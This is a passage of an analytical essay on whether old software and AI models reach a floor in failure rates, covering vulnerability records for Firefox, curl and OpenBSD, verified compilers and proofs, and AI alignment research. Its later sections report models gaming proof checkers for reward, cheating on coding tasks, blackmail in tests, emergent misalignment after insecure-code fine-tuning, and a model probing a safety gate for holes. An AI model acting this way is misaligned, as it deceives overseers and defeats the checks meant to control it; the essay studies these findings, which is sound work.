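Neither study measured how hard people were searching for flaws. Reports of old flaws in OpenBSD could have fallen because researchers lost interest in old code, and the popularity of Windows NT could have kept its reports from falling by attracting more researchers. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge the problem but couldn't correct for it, since vulnerability reports don't include the hours spent searching. The OpenBSD record is still decent evidence against an inexhaustible supply of flaws. The number in its old code appears to have declined slowly, with no sign of a floor within 7.5 years.

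### Routines without a recorded defect, and defects that surface late

The first premise, that mature software keeps failing despite patching, would be somewhat weaker if large parts of an old program had never failed. A library of mathematical routines from the Numerical Algorithms Group comes close to this. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (Hopkins and Hatton, 2019) analyzes about 30 years of the library's history. The developers had noted defects in the header of each routine, and the specifications were mathematical, which leaves less room than usual for argument about what counts as a defect.

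Of the 2,181 routines in Hopkins and Hatton's breakdown, 1,749, or 80%, had no recorded defect. If the 645 defects had fallen on routines at random, about 74% would have had none. The larger departure from chance was among the routines with the most defects. Twenty-one routines had four or more, when random placement would have produced about one at most. A routine with three known defects had a 47% chance of a fourth, compared with a 20% chance that a routine picked at random had any. Hopkins and Hatton also measured 17 properties of the code, including its length and number of decisions, but none was much use for predicting which routines would have defects.

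The clean routines are evidence against the claim that every piece of old software eventually fails, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often people ran them, which nobody knows. Hopkins and Hatton's earlier report on the same library, *Defect Patterns and Structural Properties in a Mature Well-Specified Software System* (2008), points out that some parts of even a mature system may have had very little use. The library also doubled in size over the releases they examined, so many routines were much younger than the library itself.

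Hopkins and Hatton report an "asymptotic" density of 4.9 defects per thousand executable lines for the library. This figure counts the defects recorded over the library's lifetime, most of which were presumably corrected long ago. It is not a floor, because it does not measure how many defects remain, let alone how often the library fails.

In a much larger study, *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 defects that surfaced after release with 7,128 that developers caught beforehand, all from the same open-source projects in C, C++ and Java. They sorted the defects automatically, using clues such as "steps to reproduce", which meant a report probably came from a user, or mention of a failed automated test, which meant it probably came from a developer. When researchers checked 400 of these decisions by hand, they disagreed with 12.

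Late defects differed from early ones most in the age of the code. In a random pair of one late and one early defect, the late one is in the older function about 81% of the time in the C and C++ projects and about 69% of the time in the Java projects. Size and complexity differed much less. Late defects also took longer to deal with. The median was 25 days against 14 in C and C++, and 28 against 14 in Java.

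The study measured the age of the function, not the age of the fault, so it does not prove that faults lie dormant in old code for years. In the C and C++ projects, the functions with late defects had also changed more often, so some of the faults may have come from a recent edit to an old function. The comparison is also somewhat skewed by its design, because a defect that developers catch while they are still building a feature will usually be in young code. Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that mature code accumulates unwritten assumptions, which a later change can violate without failing any test. If they are right, age alone does not make code safe to edit, and a project that keeps editing will keep producing late defects.

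### Firefox before and after April 2026

A weakness of all these records is that nobody controlled or measured the search. In 2026 the search changed so abruptly that the effect is visible without statistical analysis.

Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, contains decades of C++ code. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Firefox's developers fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs each month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total equals about 17 months of fixes at the 2025 pace.

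Mozilla had experimented with language models for some years, using them to read risky code and point out mistakes, but too many of the reports were wrong. The new system assigned each copy of a model to one file, told it the file contained a bug, and had it confirm the bug by writing and running a test that triggered it. Other parts of the system removed duplicate reports and passed the rest to engineers. Mozilla started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and later switched to Claude Mythos Preview, which found 271 of the bugs fixed in the Firefox 150 release. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort.

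Of the other 152 bugs fixed in April, outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques. AI therefore found around 345 of the 423. Without those, the month's total would still have been close to 80, about three times the usual monthly figure for 2025. Mozilla also mentions a significant increase in outside reports in the preceding months.

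One of the bugs, in the code for a heading element used in web forms, was 15 years old, and another, in a component that transforms XML documents, was 20. A third was triggered only by an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit field. *Fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, had missed it for years. A model that reads the code can notice such a fault, as a human reviewer can, and it can read far more files.

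Firefox's developers fixed about 550 security bugs from February to April 2026. If nearly all of those were already in the browser in 2025, people searching that year were finding at most about one in twenty of the existing flaws each month. The monthly count stayed level in 2025 because the search methods and effort stayed about the same, so it was compatible with either 50 or 5,000 remaining flaws.

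Of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behavior, such as visiting a malicious page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla bases the rating on symptoms, such as a crash in which the browser uses memory it has already released, and doesn't normally build an attack to check it. An attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to take over a computer, because Firefox confines each site to a restricted process. The logs also contained many failed attempts along a route that an earlier design change had closed.

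The months after April are harder to compare. The search continued. Mozilla's (2026) August advisory for Firefox 154 credits a researcher at OpenAI with finding several high-impact memory bugs, and Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that many recent releases have included more security fixes. But Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, which spreads the same number of fixes over more releases.

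Mozilla also changed how it publishes the bugs its own staff find. It used to group them under shared identifiers in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Firefox 150 had three such groups, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally, so the same bugs could produce as many as 316 entries instead of three. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies do not have to list the flaws they discover themselves. A jump in Firefox's entries this autumn may be partly or even mostly due to the new publishing practice.

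### curl, and a month without reports

curl is a tool and software library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, estimates that the library runs in thirty billion installations. He has led the project since the 1990s and publishes unusually complete figures, which make it possible to follow the same change in a much smaller program.

Stenberg's notes for January 2026 list six vulnerabilities fixed in one release. The March and June editions of his *Release presentation* (2026) list four and 18, the latter a record for one release at the time. His blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), lists nine for September and an announced 22 for the October 14 release.

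| Release in 2026 | Days since previous release | Vulnerabilities | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 63 | 6 | 2.9 |
| March | 63 | 4 | 1.9 |
| April | 49 | 8 | 4.9 |
| June | 56 | 18 | 9.6 |
| September | 70 | 9 | 3.9 |
| October | 42 | 22 | 15.7 |

The discovery rate dipped in September because the exhausted maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July. The code was no better in July than in June, but for that month the discovery rate was close to zero. The project also stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January, yet reports increased because AI tools had made them much easier to produce. In April Stenberg expected close to 50 vulnerabilities for the year, but by November the project had confirmed 81.

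Few of them were severe. Before October, curl had published only two vulnerabilities rated "high" since 2021. The October release fixed a third, in which a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released and, in principle, run the attacker's code. To succeed, the attacker needed the victim to be uploading about 135 kilobytes to that server and had to know how curl arranged its memory on the victim's machine, which differs between systems. Stenberg thinks most attempts would only crash the program. An Anthropic researcher found the flaw with the company's automated scanner.

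In early November the same scanner sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as wrong because its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. That 41 of the 45 pointed to real problems is impressive for an automated search of a program this old. But only 11% were vulnerabilities, a lower share than in other reports that year. Part of the drop came from a change of definition, which affects this series too, because the maintainers had recently raised their threshold for a low-severity vulnerability.

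The November batch is weak evidence that the serious flaws are running out. It was a single batch from one scanner, and the high-severity flaw had arrived only in September. Aisle, a security company that has found dozens of curl's vulnerabilities, told SecurityWeek that "the easy bugs are long gone". That may be true of the severe ones.

### "The defects are finite"

After the first wave of repairs, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* ended with the claim that "the defects are finite" and that developers will soon be able to find every one. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before the developer has a fix.) Its evidence is that the AI model Mythos Preview found every type of vulnerability that human experts can find, and no vulnerability that an expert could not have found. Mozilla infers that Firefox has no hidden flaws beyond human understanding, because people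 designed it in separate parts so that they could reason about it. It cautions that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complicated for people to follow.

Any given version surely has a finite number of defects, but that was also true in 2025. The important questions are how many there are and whether developers can find them faster than they add new ones. Mozilla's developers said in their later account that they had not found them all. They planned to have the models check each change as it enters the code, which would reduce the number of new defects as well as the number already there. If that works, the number of defects could level off far below where it does now.

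*Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) proposes a way to check whether tools have found nearly all the flaws in a program. If they had, the only flaws left to find would be those that developers had just introduced, so the age of newly found flaws should fall toward zero, and the number of bug fixes should fall too. In late April 2026, the average and median age of curl's vulnerabilities at discovery had not started to drop, and neither had the number of bug fixes, with 282 merged in 49 days. Stenberg concluded, "We are not close." In June, SecurityWeek reported a newly found curl flaw that was 25 years old.

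The test has a firmer basis than Stenberg gives it. By Little's law, when the number of faults in a program is steady, it equals the number added each month multiplied by the average number of months each one stays. If developers add three vulnerabilities a month and people find them after seven years on average, about 250 are present at any time. If people find them after two months on average, about six are present. The discovery rate would be three a month in both cases, so the age at discovery helps show how many vulnerabilities remain in a way that the discovery rate alone cannot.

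The average age can mislead in the short run, however. People clearing a backlog find mostly old flaws, and a better tool may turn up even older ones, so the average can stay high or rise just when the number of remaining flaws is falling fastest. Stenberg's curves also move slowly because they average over every vulnerability in curl's history. The eight published in April made up about 4% of the 188 on record, so even if all eight had been brand new, the average would have dropped by only about 4%. The ages of the latest finds alone would be more informative.

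The opposite mistake is also possible if a project's tools mainly examine new changes, as Mozilla's will. Most of the flaws they find will be recent, even if old ones remain in files that nobody searches. The test works only if the search covers old and new code about equally. It also cannot detect kinds of faults that no tool or person recognizes, because those faults are never found and so have no age at discovery.

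Stenberg's evidence is consistent with Mozilla's claim that the supply of flaws is finite, but it contradicts the impression that the end is near. He mentions a suggestion that discoveries will level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing, but says he doesn't know whether they will. If they do, it may be because few flaws remain or because the models have found all that their generation can find. The age of the flaws found would help to distinguish these explanations, and so would a search with a new model. Such a search showed that the second explanation was the right one for Firefox's level count in 2025.

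### What users met

The rate at which faults were discovered in Firefox rose about seventeenfold between 2025 and April 2026, but nothing suggests that the browser failed seventeen times as often. Most of the faults had presumably been there all along, rarely or never causing failures. Repairing them could only make the browser fail less, unless the repairs introduced new faults, so the failure rate may well have fallen while the discovery rate rose.

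Stenberg makes the same distinction for curl. Users report a problem when curl does something they did not expect, whereas AI tools tend to find problems "that no user ever ran into". Many of these problems depend on sequences of options that no real application is likely to use. They resemble the rarest faults in Adams's IBM data, except that people discovered the IBM faults only after they had caused failures.

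An attacker, however, searches for inputs that trigger faults, so a fault that no user would encounter in a thousand years can matter as soon as someone finds it. The 2026 repairs are therefore valuable even if hardly any user noticed a difference.

The records support a modest form of the first premise in the argument about floors. Programs that careful people had corrected for 20 or 30 years still contained hundreds of faults, or at least dozens, and some of them could cause failures. The records give very little support to the second premise. OpenBSD's, the only one that separates old flaws from new ones, shows the old ones declining, and the level stretch in Firefox's count ended as soon as the search improved. Neither record directly measures a failure rate, so neither proves that no floor exists. Proving that would take years of failure counts on a version that developers only repair,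 and few projects keep such a version for long because users want new features.

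## Software from which a whole class of failures was removed

The programs in these records improved as people found and repaired faults one at a time. Other developers changed how they built their software so that a whole class of faults could no longer occur, or could occur only in small parts of the code. Some failure rates then fell to zero or close to it, which is the strongest objection to the second premise, that the failure rate old software reaches is a floor.

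### Possible perfection

The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) argues that assessors could reasonably assign a probability that such a system is *perfect*, meaning that its design will never cause a critical failure, however long it runs, though it may still have minor faults. The paper calls such a system "possibly perfect".

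A high probability of perfection is different from a very low failure rate. Suppose one program has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each demand. Another has a 99% chance of being perfect and a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes it fail once in 10,000 demands. Both have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on the next demand, but over a million demands the first has about a 63% chance of failing at least once, and the second about a 1% chance.

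| Demands | Chance that the first program has never failed | Chance that the second has never failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 37% | 99% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 99% |

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) give p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n as the general formula for the probability that a program survives n demands, where p is the probability that it has no faults and q is its chance of failing on each demand if it does have some. As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, so the probability of survival approaches p.

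Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft certification works. The rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. The Airbus A320 family had flown more than 62 million flights by the time they wrote, but test flights before certification might number 1,000, far too few to establish a failure rate that low. The checks that certifiers demand rarely find faults so late in development, so the value of these checks must lie in raising p. They proposed to test this theory, but p is hard to estimate. One of their suggestions was to count how many systems built to a given standard have never failed in service.

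### A compiler with a proof

The best evidence that a complex program can be nearly perfect comes from compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a compiler for the language C, was built using *formal verification*. Its developers defined a correct translation mathematically, then constructed a computer-checked proof that the compiler produces one for every valid input. According to the CompCert manual, the resulting machine code behaves exactly as the meaning of the source program specifies.

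In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version produced different output from the majority, that compiler was presumably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

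CompCert also had faults at first. Six were in the front end, which does the early processing of C code and which the proof did not yet cover. Two more bad translations arose because the proof's description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number. The main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler whose newest version had produced no wrong translation in testing, after about six years of processor time. Yang and colleagues also found faults in the optimizing stages, which rearrange a program so that it runs faster, in every other compiler they tested, but none in those stages of CompCert.

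Test results alone would be weaker evidence, because ordinary repairs also brought LLVM's failure rate close to zero. On a million random programs, the rate was 0.21% in version 1.9, rose to 7.5% in version 2.4, and fell to 0.0002% in version 2.8. The 0.0002% figure makes LLVM look more reliable than it was, since its developers had been repairing faults that the same generator found. But Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert and through GCC and Clang (LLVM's C compiler) with optimization off. GCC mistranslated one program, and CompCert and Clang mistranslated none. In a second million, none of the three mistranslated any.

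No failures in a million tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million, so these runs could not distinguish a perfect compiler from one that rarely fails. CompCert should be treated differently because of its proof, which also applies to programs that Csmith would never generate. CompCert also produces faster code than the other two compilers do without optimization. Regehr expected those two to mistranslate a few programs in every million with their optimizers on.

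### Android's memory-safety flaws

A program has a memory-safety flaw if it can read or write memory it should not, for example past the end of a list or in memory it has already released. In C and C++, programmers have to avoid these flaws themselves. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could cause them, and further checks happen while the program runs. Programmers can bypass some of the checks in sections of code marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the Rust code in Google's Android operating system.

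Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to Google figures reported by The Hacker News (2025). Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported in November 2025 that they had dropped below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, against an industry norm of about 70%. Google concentrated on using safer languages for new code and did not rewrite most of the old code. Repairs gradually reduced the old flaws while few new ones were added. In OpenBSD, by contrast, flaws in newer code had offset about half of the decline in old ones. Because Android's developers largely stopped adding one class of flaw, they lowered the level at which new flaws balance repairs, rather than just bringing the number of flaws closer to it.

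Vander Stoep also compares the density of memory-safety flaws. Developers had found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. These figures count only discovered flaws, and people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code, so the comparison somewhat favors Rust. But even if people had missed 99% of the flaws in the Rust code, it would have 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the older figure.

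The one flaw, in unsafe Rust code in the image library CrabbyAVIF, could have let a program write past the end of a buffer. Developers caught it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would in any case have turned an attack into a crash, because it surrounds large blocks with memory that no program may access.

More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities now are not memory-safety bugs, and Rust's memory checks don't catch a program that correctly carries out the wrong instruction. Developers roll back medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often as C++ ones, which suggests that Rust also prevents some other mistakes, or that the two languages are used for different kinds of work. Old code also limits how much Rust can prevent. Mozilla has used Rust in Firefox for years but writes that it cannot stop all other work to replace decades of C++.

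### A route that Firefox closed

A design change can have a similar effect without a new language. In JavaScript, which runs on web pages and in parts of Firefox itself, objects inherit properties from shared objects called prototypes, so anyone who can alter a prototype can change the behavior of many other objects. In recent years several security researchers used this trick, called prototype pollution, to get from the restricted process that displays a website into the browser's privileged main process. Mozilla's developers froze these prototypes by default instead of repairing each case separately, so code could no longer alter them.

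Mozilla staff read the logs of the AI search behind April's record number of fixes and found many attempts to escape by this route, which the frozen prototypes had stopped. This is better evidence that the change works than an ordinary absence of bug reports, because a very capable AI tried repeatedly and failed. However, Mozilla doesn't give the number of attempts, and no number of failed attempts would prove that the change can't be bypassed.

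The same search did get past another defense in Firefox's design. RLBox isolates outside libraries within a process, but the code that checks values coming from those libraries had a gap. Other bugs that Mozilla published let an attacker reach the main process by exploiting the timing of messages or by disguising a number as an object. Freezing the prototypes didn't prevent these attacks because it closed a different route.

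### AI-written proofs and what they leave out

Most software has not been proved correct, mainly because proofs take so much work. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and coding, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). AI is quickly reducing that work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models proved 38% of a sample of theorems about a verified file system. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 that, by July 2026, had proved every lemma Kan gave it, including all 318 in a library called reglang, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. *We have proof automation now* reports strong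 proofs about part of a small decompression program in about 20 minutes, but cautions that the effort may scale poorly in larger systems.

Claude converted the compression library zlib into Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original (de Moura, 2026, *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*). *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that another Claude agent tested the result with 105 million fuzzing runs, without knowing that the code was verified, and found no memory flaws in the verified code.

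It did find two faults elsewhere. The code that opens archive files had no proofs, and it crashed on a 156-byte file whose header gave the size of its contents as several exabytes. The other fault was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that all Lean programs rely on.

The theorem alone also does not guarantee that compression makes anything smaller, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also does not cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor did not produce. CompCert once had a similar gap. Version 2.4 mistranslated some programs split across two files, so that a program could print 2 instead of 0. Researchers discovered this only when they tried to extend the proof to files compiled separately. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) identifies other places where errors could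 enter, including the mathematical models of C and the processor and the way CompCert calls outside algorithms.

Mistakes in specifications seem to be common. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software for AI agents, found 38 defective specifications in 9 of its 43 projects. Some were false of the reference program, some were impossible for any program to satisfy, and some contradicted others. Anyone who tries to prove such a specification will get stuck and may notice the mistake. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed and leave the mistake unnoticed.

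The proof checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 the release notes of Lean (2026) described a fault that let a malicious program make the checker accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Another fault, disclosed six days later, worked even against the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a mismatch between a text function's definition and its compiled code. That exploit works only if the proof relies on Lean's compiler, and Lean lists that reliance among the proof's assumptions. An honest author is unlikely to trigger any of these faults by accident, but an AI model rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted might look for them, which is a good reason to use several independent checkers.

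### What the counterpart would be for a trained model

For a trained model, the counterpart would be a change that makes some kind of misbehavior impossible on every input, along with a reason beyond testing to believe it does. Such changes exist for some kinds of action because ordinary software sits between a model and the world. The software that picks each token can set a forbidden token's probability to zero, so the model never outputs it. An agent with no access to a payment system cannot make a payment, however it was trained.

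Developers can also prove properties of this surrounding software. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) does so for rules that govern an AI system's actions. The running software was tested against the proved specification rather than verified line by line. An early run exposed a real defect within 188 random inputs, and the software later agreed with the specification on more than 70,000. The proofs do not cover the model's weights.

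Littlewood and Rushby's mathematics can help estimate how much a simple, possibly perfect part could reduce failures. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden payment in one task in 1,000, and a simple gate that blocks such payments has a 1% chance of containing any fault. If the gate's faults don't affect how often the model tries, forbidden payments will get through in at most one task in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby would add an allowance for mistakes common to both parts, such as a misunderstanding of which payments to forbid. The calculation assumes that a faulty gate fails every time it is needed, so the bound holds even if the model aims its requests at the fault. But if the model tests the gate and makes more attempts once it finds a hole, the bound could rise to 1%, the chance that the gate is faulty.

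A gate also has to detect what it is supposed to block. It can check the amount and recipient of a payment, but no simple program can determine whether a reply encourages a lonely user's unhealthy attachment. De Moura points out that a specification for an AI safety monitor encodes values as well as logic, so somebody has to decide what "correct" means before anyone can prove that the monitor is correct.

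There are also proofs about trained networks, but they are narrow. For example, researchers have proved that some small image classifiers give the same answer for a particular picture as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. A proof that a language model never deceives its users would have to cover far more weights and inputs, and it would need a mathematical definition of deception.

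## Whether AI models share the causes of residual software failures

The third premise of the argument from software to AI is that models share the causes that keep old programs failing, such as rare faults, new code and changes in use. Because developers build, correct and replace models very differently from programs, the premise could hold for only some of these causes.

### Faults in code and tendencies in weights

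Microsoft corrected one fault in Excel and left the rest alone, but a model's developers usually can't do this because the same weights help produce both good and bad answers. If nobody can remove a single misbehavior cleanly, some of it may survive every correction, which would make a minimum rate of misbehavior more likely in AI models than a minimum failure rate is in software.

Different misbehaviors produced by the same weights may share a cause. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) describes earlier research that found patterns in a model's internal activity corresponding to a toxic or hostile persona. Strengthening such a pattern made the model misbehave on many unrelated tasks, and reactivating patterns tied to ordinary helpful advice could reverse the misbehavior. Correcting a shared cause removes many failures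 at once, whereas IBM's programmers had to correct rare faults one at a time.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI also measured how much different kinds of misbehavior have in common by comparing the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of tests for cheating, deception, rule-breaking and similar behavior. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.107, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with the 15.3% to 20.8% expected by chance. This is decent evidence of some shared cause, but most of the variation has other sources. Models may therefore have a long tail of separate kinds of misbehavior, much as programs have a long tail of rare faults.

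### What further training changes

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small, specialized set of examples, can change its behavior in areas the examples never touched. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, for example by suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave them about 50% of the time.

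Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the answers. They also tried stopping training early to keep the narrow skill without the broad damage, but found no simple way to separate the two. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried a range of training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) and got much the same result.

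Training a model to behave well in some situations can also improve its behavior in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. It scored higher than a model given the same amount of standard training on 44 of 53 independently constructed tests, and by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When the 5% contained only health conversations, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The same multi-domain conversations had no significant effect when the reward was for general helpfulness, so the improvement depended on which behavior was rewarded. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) similarly found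 that narrow fine-tuning on examples written to follow a set of principles made a model safer in categories removed from the training data.

These gains had side effects, including a rise in refusals in everyday chat from 1.5% to 2.7%. Of the 53 tests, 30 showed a statistically significant improvement and three a significant decline, so about 9% of the significant changes were for the worse. That is close to Capers Jones's figure of 7% for faulty software fixes. The comparison is loose, since a lower test score is not the same as a software fault and OpenAI chose which training run to describe, but it gives no reason to think that corrections to models generally do more harm than good.

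Developers can't easily predict how far any of this spreads. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the responses. When the lengths were equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the spread is ordinary generalization from training data and that personas add little to the explanation. If so, developers may learn to predict it, but until then they have to retest everything after each correction.

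The fine-tuned models are also so unusual that they provide limited evidence about commercial ones. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a model trained on insecure code 20 times to describe itself and got five incompatible identities. The original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on school mathematics problems had also dropped from 94% to 78%, so some of its apparent misalignment may be general damage from fine-tuning.

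A correction can also fail to spread when developers want it to. After Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas resembling one of its misalignment tests, the model misbehaved less on that test but no less on other audits. However, results depend heavily on the training method. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that examples of good behavior reduced the rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 15%, and the same examples with the ethical reasoning written out reduced it to 3%. A developer who had tried only the first method could easily have mistaken 15% for the lowest achievable rate.

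### Failures that happen only sometimes

Repeating a successful test of ordinary software from the same starting state adds no information, but an AI model that samples its answers can pass the same test 9,999 times and then fail. If each attempt independently has a 0.0001 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. It is 9.5% over 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% over 100,000. To keep it to 1% over 10,000 attempts, the developer would need a failure rate of one in a million.

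Sampling can keep a model's failure rate from ever reaching exactly zero. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every possible token a probability above zero, so no answer is impossible unless the surrounding software rules it out. But these probabilities can be extremely small. If a forbidden sentence has 20 tokens, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of following the ones before it, the model will produce that sentence once in 10^120 attempts on average. Sampling alone therefore doesn't explain why a failure rate would stay high enough for anyone to notice.

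Random failures in AI models are harder to reproduce than failures in ordinary software, but they are easier to correct by taking the majority answer from several attempts. If a model answers a question wrongly in 10% of independent attempts, the majority of three attempts will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If it answers wrongly in 90% of attempts, voting raises the error rate to 97%. Whether repetition can lower a failure rate therefore depends on how much of the error is random.

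### Splitting errors into a systematic and a random part

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error using the formula error = bias² + variance. *Bias* reflects a consistent tendency toward a wrong answer, and *variance* reflects differences between attempts. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose errors are entirely random.

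The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025 and now old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to disconnection. On all of them, the random share of the error grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Even when attempts at the same question were split by length, the longer half had a larger random share of error, though about as many right answers.

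Model size had no consistent effect on how random the errors were. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, more random on the hardest. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so the models learned the correct goal before they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

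Critics attacked both the measure and this conclusion. RobertM, in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, notes that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their blog post to describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as "inconsistent".

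Graham and colleagues found a more specific problem. Whenever a model's most common answer is correct, the formula assigns nearly all of the error to variance. When they ran invented answers through the original code, a model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000 for incoherence, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. A model that improves from usually wrong to usually right will therefore look more incoherent even if its answers vary no more than before. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed three model families with four other measures, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. All four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

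The result about longer reasoning is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer options seem plausible than a short one can. The effect would then come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the random share combines failures with different causes and remedies.

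The most useful experiment on whether error rates have a floor attracted little criticism. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Where a developer can repeat the work enough times, random error can therefore be brought as close to zero as they want, but systematic error remains until someone changes the model. Repetition is much less practical once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, though a developer could have several copies vote on an action before it happens. Most of the study's tasks measured mistakes rather than misbehavior, so the proportions of random and systematic error may differ for misbehavior.

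### New models and harder work

Most of OpenBSD's code stayed the same for years, so evidence about it remained useful. AI developers often replace a model within months, and because training can change any of its behavior, the new model's test record has to start again. A model in service for six months never gets beyond the early part of the k/t curve. A popular model can answer an enormous number of requests in that time, but its weights don't improve with use unless the developer retrains it.

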